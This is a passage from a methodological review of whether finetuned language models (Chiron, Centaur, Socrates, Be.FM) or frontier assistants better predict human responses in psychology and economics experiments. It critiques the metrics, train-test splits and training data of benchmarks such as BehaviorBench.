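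| Model | Distribution error | Error in Cohen's d | Correlation of d with human d | Correct direction, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 0.0755 | 0.224 | 0.873 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6, not finetuned | 0.1248 | 0.798 | 0.673 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.1255 | 1.254 | 0.679 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1402 | 1.957 | 0.703 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.1638 | 3.895 | 0.540 | 33 |

Chiron's distribution error is 40% lower than that of the Qwen model it started from, and 54% lower than that of GPT-6 Sol. Despite its name, this measure compares only the means and standard deviations of the conditions, so the distribution with peaks at 3 and 5 would get a perfect score of zero. The result is good evidence that Chiron predicts the level and spread of answers better than the other models do, but no evidence about the shape of the distribution.

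Chiron predicted the correct direction for 38 of the 42 effects (90.5%), three to five more than the other models. If the effects were independent, the 95% interval for Chiron would run from about 78% to 96%, which includes the other four models' scores. But several effects often come from the same study, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Chiron did worst on one measure, which was how well the simulations agreed with 53 human results about statistical significance. Ye and colleagues scored this agreement with F1, which rises when a model finds significant effects and falls with false alarms and misses. Chiron scored 0.678 and the others 0.741 to 0.785. Ye and colleagues point out that F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting that an effect will not be significant. Chiron did this 14 times and the others only two to five times, but Chiron found 20 of the significant effects while the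 others found 29 to 31.

However, Chiron isn't ahead of the other models when correct predictions of both effects and non-effects are counted. The published scores imply that it predicted 34 of the 53 results correctly, while the other models predicted 32 to 36. Chiron's errors are mostly effects that the original study found and it missed, while the other models' errors are mostly effects they predicted that the study didn't find. Even a perfect model would miss some effects, because a new sample of real people of the same size would too.

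### When a few effects dominate the average

The largest gap in the table is in the error in Cohen's d. Chiron's error is 82.2% to 94.3% lower than the frontier models', a result Ye and colleagues include in their abstract. It is 72% lower than the unfinetuned Qwen model's. These errors are averages over 25 effects from only eight studies. When a model's answers hardly vary, d can be enormous, and a single such value can determine the average.

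Suppose the outcome is the average of ten ratings, and a model simulates 100 participants in each of two conditions. In each condition, all participants give identical answers, except one who gives one rating one point higher. The standard deviation within each condition is then 0.01. If the two conditions differ by one point, d is 100. If the human d is 0.5, this effect alone adds 99.5 / 25 = 3.98 to the average error, which is more than GPT-6 Sol's score of 3.895.

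The frontier models' answers sometimes vary this little. In one management study, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each had a pair of conditions in which its answers didn't vary at all, which leaves d undefined for that pair. Ye and colleagues mention this but don't explain how they scored those pairs.

The error in d is therefore a poor measure of how well the frontier models predict the direction and relative size of effects. Claude Opus 5.5 has more than twice the error of the unfinetuned Qwen model, yet its effect sizes correlate slightly better with the human ones and it predicted the direction of one more effect correctly. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by converting effects to correlations, which can't exceed 1. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 100 becomes 0.9998 and a d of 0.5 becomes 0.24, and the difference between them falls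 from 99.5 to 0.76. The median error in d would also show how well the models predict a typical effect.

Chiron's advantage probably doesn't depend on a few extreme values, because it also has the lowest distribution error, which isn't a standardised effect. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a single extreme value can distort it, although exaggerating every effect equally would not. With 25 independent effects, the 95% intervals for the correlation would overlap, at about 0.73 to 0.94 for Chiron and 0.43 to 0.86 for Claude Opus 5.5.

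Chiron's error of 0.224 is easier to interpret when compared with the error from predicting no effect in every experiment, which Ye and colleagues don't give. The average human effect in Cui and colleagues' collection is r = 0.24, or a d of about 0.5. If the 25 test effects are typical of that collection, always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.5. Chiron's error would then be roughly half that, and all four of the other models would have done worse than always predicting zero.

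The second reference point is a perfect model. The test conditions have about 95 participants on average, and two samples of that size from the same population would give values of d that differ by about 0.16 by chance. By this rough estimate, Chiron's 0.224 is fairly close to the best score a model could be expected to get on this test.

### How new were the test studies?

Ye and colleagues kept all conditions of a study on the same side of the train-test split, but they allowed studies from the same article to fall on both sides. Psychologists often publish several studies in one article, and later studies tend to reuse the scenario or questions of earlier ones. According to the dataset's identifiers, which give the journal, article and study, eight of the 15 test studies come from an article that also supplied training studies. In one case, Chiron was trained on study 6b of an article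 and tested on study 6a.

For these eight studies, the test may be closer to predicting new conditions of a familiar experiment, which the Socrates models did much better than predicting new studies. The other seven come from four articles. Separate scores for those seven would more fairly measure how well Chiron predicts unfamiliar research, but Ye and colleagues report only the overall results. Every test study also comes from one of the five journals that supplied the training studies.

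The models didn't receive the same prompts either. Chiron's prompts used the format it had trained on, while the other models' prompts followed Cui and colleagues' procedure. Cui and colleagues had tested their prompts on GPT-4 and adapted those that failed to reproduce the human pattern or convey the manipulation. They had adapted the prompts for five of Chiron's 15 test studies. For two of these, they added an instruction to focus on a team member's gender and reflect common gender stereotypes.

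An instruction like that could make simulated participants more alike and exaggerate the difference between conditions, so part of the frontier models' error may come from the prompts. However, relative to the human effects, GPT-4's effects tended to be smaller in the adapted studies than in the others. Testing the unfinetuned Qwen model with Chiron's exact prompts would show how much of the improvement came from training.

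Ye and colleagues attribute the frontier models' larger errors to post-training, because the Qwen model they call the "base model" did better. But Qwen's developers announced that model as a tool for agentic coding, so it was probably post-trained too. If so, the comparison is between post-trained models and can't show what post-training does to a base model.

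## How do finetuned models compare with frontier systems?

BehaviorBench, a 2026 benchmark, is the broadest comparison so far. On it, frontier assistants are better at predicting what a particular person will do, but the finetuned model Centaur ranks second of 20 models at reproducing the distribution of a group's answers. That rank depends on how the distributions are elicited. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro states percentages instead of simulating people one by one, it comes closer to the human distributions than Centaur does on every task.

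### Seven games and a personality test

Huang and colleagues released BehaviorBench in June 2026 and later revised it to include models from July. Part of the human data comes from MobLab, an online platform for economic games and the employer of one of the benchmark's authors. It covers seven games:

- In the dictator game, a player divides $100 with someone who has no say in the matter.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then both get nothing.
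- In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, the money triples, and the banker decides how much to return.
- In the public goods game, four players choose how much of $20 to put into a shared project.
- In the bomb game, a player opens any number of 100 boxes and earns a point for each, but earns nothing if one of them contains the bomb.
- In the beauty contest, the winner is the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the group's average.
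- Push/Pull is a Prisoner's Dilemma played with two cards.

The rest of the human data comes from a Big Five personality test, in which volunteers from 158 countries rated 50 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Their median age was 22, so they don't represent any country's population.

In nine of the 12 tasks, a model makes predictions about people. In the games, it predicts a first move from the rules alone, a next move from the player's earlier rounds, or a move in one game from the player's moves in others. In the personality test, it predicts answers, trait scores or age from other facts about the person. For each task, Huang and colleagues pool the model's predictions and measure the Wasserstein distance between the pooled predictions and the human distribution. For eight of the nine tasks, they also score each prediction against the actual result for that person.

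The other three tasks are winning the beauty contest against recorded human players, completing summaries of research papers, and answering questions from an economics olympiad. These count only towards the individual ranking, so that ranking partly reflects general ability.

### Two rankings

Huang and colleagues rank 20 models by win rate, which is the share of the other 19 models that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. The table shows five of the models. The last two columns compare each model's predictions with the human answers, averaged over the nine tasks. A spread of 1 means that the predictions have the same standard deviation as the human answers, and the error in the mean is measured in human standard deviations.

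| Model | Rank, individuals | Rank, distributions | Spread | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Centaur's answers vary almost as much as people's. Huang and colleagues report the same comparison for six general models, whose answers vary only 0.53 to 0.70 times as much as people's. Three of the six, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GLM-5.2, predict people's mean answer better than Centaur.

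Win rates can combine tasks with different units, but they ignore margins. When predicting a survey answer from the person's earlier answers, Claude Opus 4.6 has a distance of 0.43. Its win over GPT 5.4, at 0.46, counts as much as its win over one of the Socrates models, at 0.96. The three leaders on distributions are still clearly separated. Their average win rates, calculated from the published scores, are roughly 85% for Gemini, 76% for Centaur and 70% for Claude Opus 5.

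All the models are far from perfect. On average, the lowest distance any model achieves on a task is 4.6 times the bootstrap estimate of sampling noise. Hu and colleagues tested older models on SimBench and similarly called the best simulations "meaningful but modest".

The ratio averages 4.6 but varies widely between tasks. The best model is at only 1.3 to 1.7 times the noise for answers to single survey items, but at 4.6 to 9.4 times for the games. Each survey task has 1,000 answers spread over 50 items, or about 20 per item, so the noise is large and easy to approach. The lower survey ratios therefore don't show that the models are better at predicting answers to personality tests than behaviour in games.

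Accuracy in predicting individual answers is also modest. With five possible answers, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The best model was right 32.4% of the time when given only a person's demographic traits, and 49.0% when also given the person's answers to related items.

### When every simulated player makes the same move

The scores for first moves in the games show how extreme variance collapse can be. In the dictator game, 11 of the 20 models have exactly the same distance from the human answers, 25.8 on a scale of 100. They probably all gave the same answer every time, most likely an even split. In the bomb game, 12 models share a distance of 17.7, probably because they always opened 50 boxes, which maximises the expected number of points. Centaur's distance in that game is 5.6.

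Push/Pull has only two possible moves, so its distances are more informative. Three Claude models score 57.0, the worst possible result, which means they always chose the same card and 57% of people chose the other one. Three recent GPT models score between 42 and 43, which is what a model would get by choosing the more popular card almost every time. Choosing by coin toss would have scored about 7, better than 19 of the 20 models.

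In this task, every simulated player receives the same prompt, which contains the rules of the game and nothing about the person. Responses therefore vary only through random sampling, and they hardly vary when the model is confident about the best move.

For some other tasks, a narrow spread is a reasonable response to the prompt. In five of the nine, the prompt tells the model that it is an expert in psychology and asks it to predict a person's answer, trait score or age. Suppose the facts in the prompt explain a share R² of the variance in people's answers. The best possible single guesses, measured by squared error, then have a standard deviation of

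√R² × the human standard deviation.

If the facts explain a quarter of the variance in answers, ideal guesses have half the standard deviation of the answers. Claude Opus 5 can therefore have a spread of 0.53 and still rank first on individuals. The two rankings differ partly because scoring single guesses favours narrow predictions.

Pooling such guesses can still badly misrepresent a population. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second, which turns a ten-point difference into a hundred-point one. In the Pew report on synthetic survey respondents, Smith found a similar tendency to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

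### Asking frontier models for percentages

Huang and colleagues also had 17 of the models state the whole distribution in a single answer. Most general models came closer to the human data this way. The finetuned models tended to get worse, and Centaur, which was trained to continue a participant's session, fell to last place.

Huang and colleagues rank the two methods separately. But a researcher can choose the best method for each model, so it is useful to compare Centaur's simulated answers with Gemini's stated percentages. Lower scores are better, and each row has its own unit.

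| Task | Centaur, simulated | Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulated | Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move in a game | 16.9 | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Next move in the same game | 11.1 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Move in a different game | 13.9 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Survey answer, from demographics | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Survey answer, from earlier answers | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Survey answer, from related answers | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
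| Trait score, from demographics | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Trait score, from other traits | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Age, from traits | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

When the frontier models state percentages directly, Gemini outperforms Centaur on all nine tasks and Claude Opus 5 outperforms it on eight. Gemini does this without information about the individual people, which the simulations have in eight of the tasks. The BehaviorBench results therefore give little reason to prefer Centaur to a frontier model if only the overall distribution is needed.

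Simulated answers are still useful because a list of percentages for each question doesn't show how one person's answers relate to each other or how a player reacts to the previous round.

The frontier models may also be reproducing published results from their training data, for example when they give the right percentages for the dictator game. Both human datasets have been on public websites for some time, and researchers have studied these games for decades. Any such advantage wouldn't carry over to a new experiment.

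### How much did Socrates lose?

The Socrates models perform very unevenly on BehaviorBench. The Llama version trained by supervised finetuning has the lowest distance of all 20 models for first moves in the games, at 16.3. This is impressive because it was trained on survey experiments and its average includes the worst possible score for Push/Pull, where it gave no usable answer. Without that game, its distance would be 11.2, compared with 15.8 for Centaur and 22.1 for Gemini's simulated answers.

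Socrates predicts a person's survey answers no better when it is also given their other answers. It was correct 24.0% of the time with demographic traits alone, 23.5% when the person's earlier answers were added, and 24.0% with the answers to related items. Claude Opus 5's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 40.6% and 49.0% under the same conditions. Socrates's training examples each contained a profile and one question, so it was never trained to use a person's other answers.

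Its good results in the games may therefore be due more to the variety of its answers than to knowledge of how people play. The score of a uniform guess would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

The most striking failure is on the economics olympiad, where both supervised versions of Socrates scored 0.0% and frontier models scored up to 95.6%. The questions have four options, so a model that knew no economics and guessed would score about 25%. Its chance of getting all 124 questions wrong would be less than one in a quadrillion.

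The cause is almost certainly the answer format. The training prompts require a whole number and nothing else, while the olympiad questions require a letter. Push/Pull requires a word, and neither supervised version gave a usable answer there either, even though the prompt for the first move included an instruction not to answer with a number.

The versions of Socrates trained by direct preference optimisation support this explanation. Their training used the same human data, but they could still answer in other formats and scored 70.3% (Qwen) and 39.7% (Llama). Training on human responses therefore doesn't in itself remove a model's knowledge of economics. Researchers could test how much of this knowledge the supervised versions retain by numbering the options from 1 to 4 or reading the probabilities of the four letters, but Huang and colleagues report neither test.

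Formatting problems explain only part of the poor scores on individual predictions. When predicting a player's next move, the supervised Qwen version was off by an average of 35.9 points out of 100, compared with 17.7 for Claude Opus 5. These averages include the Push/Pull game, where Huang and colleagues counted every unusable answer as an error of 100 points. Without that game, the averages are 26.8 and 17.1, so about half of the gap remains.

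### Finetuning on the benchmark's own sources

Huang and colleagues also tested whether finetuning can improve both kinds of prediction at once. They trained low-rank adapters for two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 649,394 examples covering 11 of the 12 tasks. This continued the group's earlier work on Be.FM (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025), a family of models also finetuned from open language models. Training took about 60 GPU hours for the small model and 600 for the large one.

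The scores for distributions improved by 46% to 63%, and those for individuals by 4.0% to 12.3%. So improving one doesn't have to worsen the other, at least when a model starts out poor at both. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains differ because matching a group requires only p(y | c), while predicting a person requires p(y | x, c).

The training data and the benchmark have no participants in common, but they come from the same sources and use the same games and the same 50 personality items. The benchmark therefore tests the finetuned models on new people answering questions from the training data, which is much easier than predicting the results of a new experiment. For predicting survey answers from demographics alone, the training set has 88,300 examples, or nearly 1,800 per item. A program that copied the share of people who gave each answer in the training data would probably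 match the test distribution almost as well as another human sample would. Huang and colleagues don't report how such a program would do.

For the same reason, comparing these finetuned models with Centaur, Socrates or the frontier models would be unfair, because those models had no special training on these games and items. An earlier version of the paper called the finetuned models Be.FM-1.5 and described them as the best at predicting distributions, but the revised leaderboard omits them.

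Huang and colleagues kept one game, Push/Pull, out of the training data. The finetuned models' score on that game would be the best available evidence of whether they can predict behaviour in an unfamiliar game, but the published results for individual games cover only the 20 benchmarked models, not the finetuned ones.

### Predicting treatment effects without finetuning

BehaviorBench measures how well models predict behaviour in fixed situations, not how well they predict changes in behaviour between conditions. The largest test of predicted treatment effects is the GPT-4 study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, described in the first section.

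The study first circulated in 2024 as a working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. It reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, "equaling or surpassing" the accuracy of human forecasters. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and claims more cautiously that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't be the main explanation.

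Ashokkumar and colleagues also collected 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for the 606 effects in these studies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, noted in a commentary on the study. A correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. Suppose the true effect of a message is τ and a model always predicts 2τ. The correlation is then a perfect 1, but the error is

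|2τ − τ| = |τ|,

which is exactly the error of someone who always predicts no effect. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), in a later revision, points out that GPT-4's raw predictions had a large error compared with those of human forecasters, despite the high correlation.

If the exaggeration is stable, a researcher can estimate the factor from past experiments and divide new predictions by it. Even uncorrected predictions are useful for choosing between messages, because doubling every effect doesn't change how the messages rank. Bickley also highlights the finding that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

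Finetuned models have not yet matched these results on a similar scale. Chiron predicted effect sizes well, but it was tested on only 25 of them. Accurate predictions of individuals don't show that a model can predict treatment effects. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* cites a comparison by Toubia and colleagues (2025) on 11 behavioural economics experiments, in which simulations predicted individuals accurately but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

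### A company's model of individual choices

In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) make the strongest published claim that a small finetuned model beats frontier models at predicting individuals. They finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on people's choices in difficult situations, such as being pressured by a manager to break a rule. The model receives the person's age, sex and scores on up to 74 psychological traits, along with some of the person's own account of the situation. It predicts which option the person chose, usually out of five.

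| Traits in the prompt | Finetuned Llama | Llama without finetuning | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0% | 42.7% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| 20 | 62.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| 74 | 62.8% | 42.7% | 46.8% |

The finetuned model and Claude did not differ significantly with only the Big Five traits, but the finetuned model led by 16 points with 20 traits. Yellin and colleagues conclude that finetuning can make a general model use such detailed profiles, but a prompt alone can't.

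All four authors list OMGene AI Lab as their affiliation. The lab developed the model, collected the data through its own app, and promotes uses such as negotiation analysis and decision support, so the authors have a commercial interest in a good result. Other researchers can't check the result because the dataset is proprietary.

The test's design also allows another explanation. Yellin and colleagues held out a quarter of the 55 situations, but they don't say that they held out any participants. Each participant responded to several situations, so many of the people in the test had probably contributed other answers to the training data. A detailed profile can identify a person, so the finetuned model could have learned that the person with these particular scores tends to avoid confrontation, whether or not the scores themselves predict it. Claude had no access to those other answers.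 Testing on new people in new situations would settle the question.

The margins of error are also too small. Yellin and colleagues calculated them by resampling participants, which leaves out the uncertainty from testing only about 14 situations. They report no distributional scores, so their results don't show whether the finetuned model would predict the split of choices in a group better than Claude would.

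### Which generation of models the evidence covers

The newest models in BehaviorBench are GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026. Yellin and colleagues used older models, including the small GPT-5 Mini. Ashokkumar and colleagues report their main results for GPT-4, from 2023.

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues tested Chiron against frontier models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which appears to be the only later comparison with a finetuned model. They had the frontier models simulate participants one at a time, the method that put such models at a disadvantage on BehaviorBench. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a finetuned model's predictions and the percentages that a frontier model released since the summer of 2026 gives when asked for them directly.

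## Which human data shapes a model's expectations about choices?

A model's prior over choices is the distribution it predicts before it is shown any of a participant's behaviour. For someone about to choose between a safe payment and a gamble, the prior might be 70% safe and 30% risky. A forecast of a new experiment depends heavily on this prior because nobody has taken part yet. The prior comes partly from pretraining text and partly from the human data used in finetuning, and post-training can shift it too. Researchers have measured the effect of adding participants to the finetuning data, but they know much less about the effect of adding different experiments or different kinds of people.

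### How quickly a session changes the prediction

A simple Bayesian model shows what a prior does. Suppose the prior is worth a safe choices and b risky ones, as if the model had already watched someone make them. After a participant has made s safe and r risky choices, the predicted probability that the next one is safe is

(a + s) / (a + b + s + r).

A prior equivalent to seeing 7 safe and 3 risky choices predicts a 70% chance that the next choice is safe. After three more risky choices, the prediction falls to 7/13, or 54%. A prior equivalent to seeing 70 safe and 30 risky choices also starts at 70%, but the same three choices lower it only to 70/103, or 68%.

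Which prior is better depends on how much people differ. The weak prior suits a population in which people's individual rates of safe choices average 70% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and the strong prior suits one in which the standard deviation is only 5 points. A model can learn how much people differ only from data that include several choices by the same person.

This is only an analogy for how a session in the prompt changes a language model's predictions. The model doesn't store counts of imaginary choices, and its predictions needn't follow the formula. But training data can affect both where the predictions start and how much each choice changes them.

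The datasets described so far differ greatly in which of the two they train. Psych-101 has about 178 choices per person, and Centaur has to predict only the first of them from the prior alone. In SocSci210, each prompt has a single question, so every response trains only the prior.

An average score over whole sessions is also a poor measure of the prior, because the model has already seen some of the participant's choices when it makes nearly all of its predictions. The first-move task in BehaviorBench is a better test. Of the 20 models that Huang and colleagues compared, Centaur came closest to people's first moves in the bomb game. Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes two similar tests of risk-taking, one with a balloon that can burst and one with cards that can lose points. In the dictator game, however, Centaur's distance from people's first moves was 26.2, slightly worse than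 the 25.8 of the models that probably always split the money evenly. These results fit the idea that Centaur's prior reflects the kinds of task it was trained on, but two games are too few to establish it.

### What pretraining already supplies

The best evidence on pretraining comes from Oh and Gobet, who compared each of their models before and after finetuning on Psych-101. Finetuning improved negative log-likelihood by 0.203 for the smallest Qwen model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.138 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For Llama, the gain shrank from 0.295 with 1 billion parameters to 0.158 with 8 billion. Larger models learn more from their pretraining text, apparently including some of what smaller models have to learn from human data.

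How well the models predict people's choices before finetuning depends on the task. In one experiment, people choose between two products using expert ratings. Before finetuning, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.49 and the largest 0.19 (lower is better), and afterwards both scored between 0.08 and 0.09. Most of what the large model needed for this task came from pretraining. In another experiment, people choose between money now and more money later. The largest Qwen model scored 0.70 before finetuning, no better than a coin toss (0.69), and 0.44 afterwards. Pretraining alone didn't enable it to make useful predictions of these choices, even though much has been written about human impatience.

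The gain comes from the human data, not just from further training. As a control, Oh and Gobet tested Hermes and Nemotron, two model families that their developers had finetuned for general instruction-following or reasoning. None of these models predicted Psych-101 better than its base model did.

These results still don't isolate the prior, because the scores cover whole sessions. A finetuned model may do better because it assigns different probabilities to first choices, because it makes better use of later ones, or because it has learned which keys a participant may press. Scoring only each session's first choice would help separate these explanations, but Oh and Gobet don't report those scores.

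### More participants or more experiments?

Oh and Gobet also trained models on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half of Psych-101. Each subset contained all the smaller ones and included participants from all 160 experiments. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, successive doublings of the data improved the score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

Together these four steps account for 0.046 of the total gain of 0.138, or a third. The other two thirds came from the first sixteenth of the data, which averages only about 21 participants per experiment. Data from a few people seems to be enough for a model to learn most of what it can about behaviour in a familiar task.

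The test cannot show whether a greater variety of experiments helps, because the number of experiments never changed. Oh and Gobet call the benefit of variety "unmeasured", though they suspect that it matters more than the number of participants. The test in which the Socrates models' performance levelled off has the same limitation.

The next table gives some indirect evidence from new experiments. It shows how well the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted human responses in 15 experiments from Psych-201, before and after finetuning on Psych-101. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

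| Kind of task | New experiments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Other decisions | 2 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Planning over several steps | 2 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Language, perception and others | 7 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Predictions improved most on bandit tasks, and Psych-101 contains many of them. They improved least on the two planning experiments, even though both are versions of the two-step task, which is also in Psych-101. So similarity to the training tasks doesn't predict the gain in any simple way, at least with so few experiments. In the SubPOP results, gains varied across topics, which fits the idea that variety matters, but topics also differ in how predictable people's answers are.

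Kolluri and colleagues argue that breadth is essential for a general model of social science experiments. They support this with a map of question topics, on which SocSci210 covers a much wider range than SubPOP or Psych-101. The map shows that the dataset is varied, but it doesn't show that variety improves predictions. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train models on the same number of responses drawn from, say, 20, 80 or 160 experiments, then compare the models' predictions for new experiments.

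### Be.FM's mix of games, surveys and abstracts

Be.FM is the most deliberate attempt at variety. Xie and colleagues released this family of behavioural foundation models in May 2025. They finetuned instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on three kinds of data:

| Source | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Economic games on the MobLab platform | about 68,800 | 82,057 observations |
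| Big Five personality test | 17,667 | 883,350 answers |
| Papers in the *American Economic Review* | – | 2,703 titles and abstracts |

A model can learn something different from each source. The games have only 1.2 observations per player, so they mostly show the prior over choices, meaning what people do with little or no history. The personality test has 50 answers from each person, so a model can learn how one answer predicts another. The abstracts describe findings but rarely give the share of people who chose each option.

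Although the developers call the models open, researchers have to request access, according to the Be.FM page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The same group used a similar mix for the models it finetuned alongside BehaviorBench. About 41% of the 649,394 examples come from games, 55% from the personality test and 4% from research papers.

Huang and colleagues say they prioritised breadth of sources over depth within each. But they trained only on the complete mix, so their results can't show what any one source contributed.

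About 13% of the training examples might work against the prior. They teach the model to win the beauty contest, using the numbers that would have beaten the recorded players, while other examples from the same game teach it which numbers people actually pick. The prompts differ, so a model can in principle keep the two tasks apart, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether training on one affected the other.

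### When one kind of training harms another

Oh and Gobet tested Socrates and Be.FM on Psych-101, which neither model had been trained on. They report that Socrates did worse than its starting model on several tasks, while Be.FM improved modestly on tasks that overlapped with its training. They conclude that learning to predict a group's distribution of responses can interfere with predicting one person's choices trial by trial.

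Socrates scored far worse than guessing. Over 46 experiments, the Qwen version averaged 8.65 and the Llama version 15.07, compared with 0.98 for guessing. Ignorance of human behaviour can't explain this, because a model that knew nothing could guess. In one task, the transcript records only one possible key press, yet the Llama version's score was equivalent to giving that key a probability of about 1 in 280,000.

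The most likely cause is the answer format, as with the economics olympiad. Socrates learned to reply with whole numbers, while most Psych-101 participants press letter keys. On a reasoning task that people answered in percentages, the Llama version scored 3.40, only somewhat worse than the 2.71 of an untuned Llama model. However, it scored 18.42 on a learning task in which people also typed probability estimates, which is an exception to the pattern. In the Bayesian analogy, Socrates has such a strong prior for numbers that a whole session of letters barely changes it. Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one would show how much interference remains apart from the format problem.

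The modest gain for Be.FM is also doubtful. Be.FM improved on one version of the horizon task, from 0.44 to 0.39, but it averaged 0.99 over all 46 experiments, worse than the Llama base model's 0.92. The behavioural data may not be the cause of that worse average, because Be.FM started from an instruction-tuned model, and Hermes, a general assistant of the same size from the same Llama family, scored a similar 0.98.

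Oh and Gobet's own models show clearer signs of interference. Finetuning on Psych-101 significantly lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems in six of eight models, by 25 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and 12 in the largest. It also made some small models worse at predicting human responses in new experiments. One of these was a Stroop task, which tests how people handle conflicting information, such as the word "red" printed in blue ink. The score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model worsened from 0.28 to 0.63 (lower is better), while that of the 14-billion model improved from 0.21 to 0.15. Larger models may have more capacity to learn new behaviour without losing existing abilities.

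### Who the participants are

If a prompt contains no information about a participant, the best prediction is an average over the people in the training data. Suppose 80% of them are students, who choose the safe option 60% of the time, and the rest choose it 80% of the time. The model should learn a prior of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. For a population with 10% students, the correct figure would be 78%.

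A researcher can correct for this by describing the participants and averaging over the target population, as in silicon sampling. This works only for traits that are recorded in the training data and whose relation to choices the model has learned. It also can't correct for differences between students who volunteer for experiments and those who don't.

The main datasets draw on different kinds of people. The participants in SocSci210 are all American, while the Big Five volunteers come from many countries and are mostly young. MobLab's players come from more than 50 countries. Psych-101 combines samples from many laboratories, including adolescents, older adults and people with psychotic illness.

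Many psychologists also recruit paid online workers, who may have seen similar tasks many times. No one has tested how the share of training data from these workers, or from students, affects a model's prior.

Cleaning the data narrows it further. Huang and colleagues kept 379,754 of 569,795 MobLab records. Among other things, they removed games with unusual stakes, group sizes or roles so that players would face comparable payoffs. This makes the benchmark fair, but a model trained on the remaining records learns how people divide the standard $100 and has no examples of how they behave when the amount changes.

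### Which studies reach the training data

A model can learn only from studies whose data or results are available, and those studies may not be typical. Suppose the true effect of a message is d = 0.2, and many teams test it with 50 people in each condition. Only an observed d above about 0.4 would be statistically significant. If journals published only the significant results in the expected direction, the published effects would average about 0.5, and a model trained on them would learn to predict effects two and a half times the true size.

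This risk is greatest for models trained on published statistics, such as Chiron. Testing on held-out studies from the same journals wouldn't reveal the problem, because their effects would be exaggerated in the same way. SocSci210 should be less affected, since TESS selects proposals before anyone knows the results.

Psych-101 depends on researchers who shared their trial-by-trial data. These researchers may run different kinds of experiments from those who don't share theirs, but it is unclear how this would change a model's prior. Researchers could measure such effects by training one model on published studies and another on an equally large set that includes unpublished ones, then testing both on new experiments.

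### Do the predictions transfer to other countries?

The most direct evidence comes from surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on country-level results from two international surveys of culture. Their method adjusts the probabilities of the first answer token to bring the predicted distribution closer to the real one. It clearly outperformed the alternatives they tested, including on countries, questions and an entire survey held out of training.

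Even the best models still had trouble, especially with new questions. New questions were probably harder because the models couldn't draw on answers to the same question from similar countries. The Socrates models probably did better on new conditions than on new outcomes for a similar reason, since with a new condition a model can still draw on other answers to a familiar question.

There is less evidence about choices in experiments. One of the Psych-201 experiments that Oh and Gobet used compares economic preferences across 11 countries. Finetuning on Psych-101 improved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on it from 0.45 to 0.38. But this is a single figure for all participants, so it could hide large differences between countries. The model also had each person's earlier choices to work from, which can make up for a prior that is wrong for the person's country.

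Cao and colleagues predicted how people in different countries answer survey questions, not how they respond to an experimental treatment. A model could correctly predict that two countries differ in their average trust in government and still be wrong about whether a message would raise trust in both. Testing this would require experiments run in several countries, with some countries held out of training. No such test of a finetuned model appears to have been published.

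## When can predicted responses stand in for participants?

A researcher could use predicted responses to choose which experiments to run, to supplement a small human sample, or to replace participants altogether. These uses depend on different properties of the predictions:

| Use | What the predictions have to get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Which conditions have larger effects than others |
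| Supplementing a human sample | Which people answer higher or lower than others in the same condition |
| Replacing participants | The result itself, with no human answers to reveal an error |

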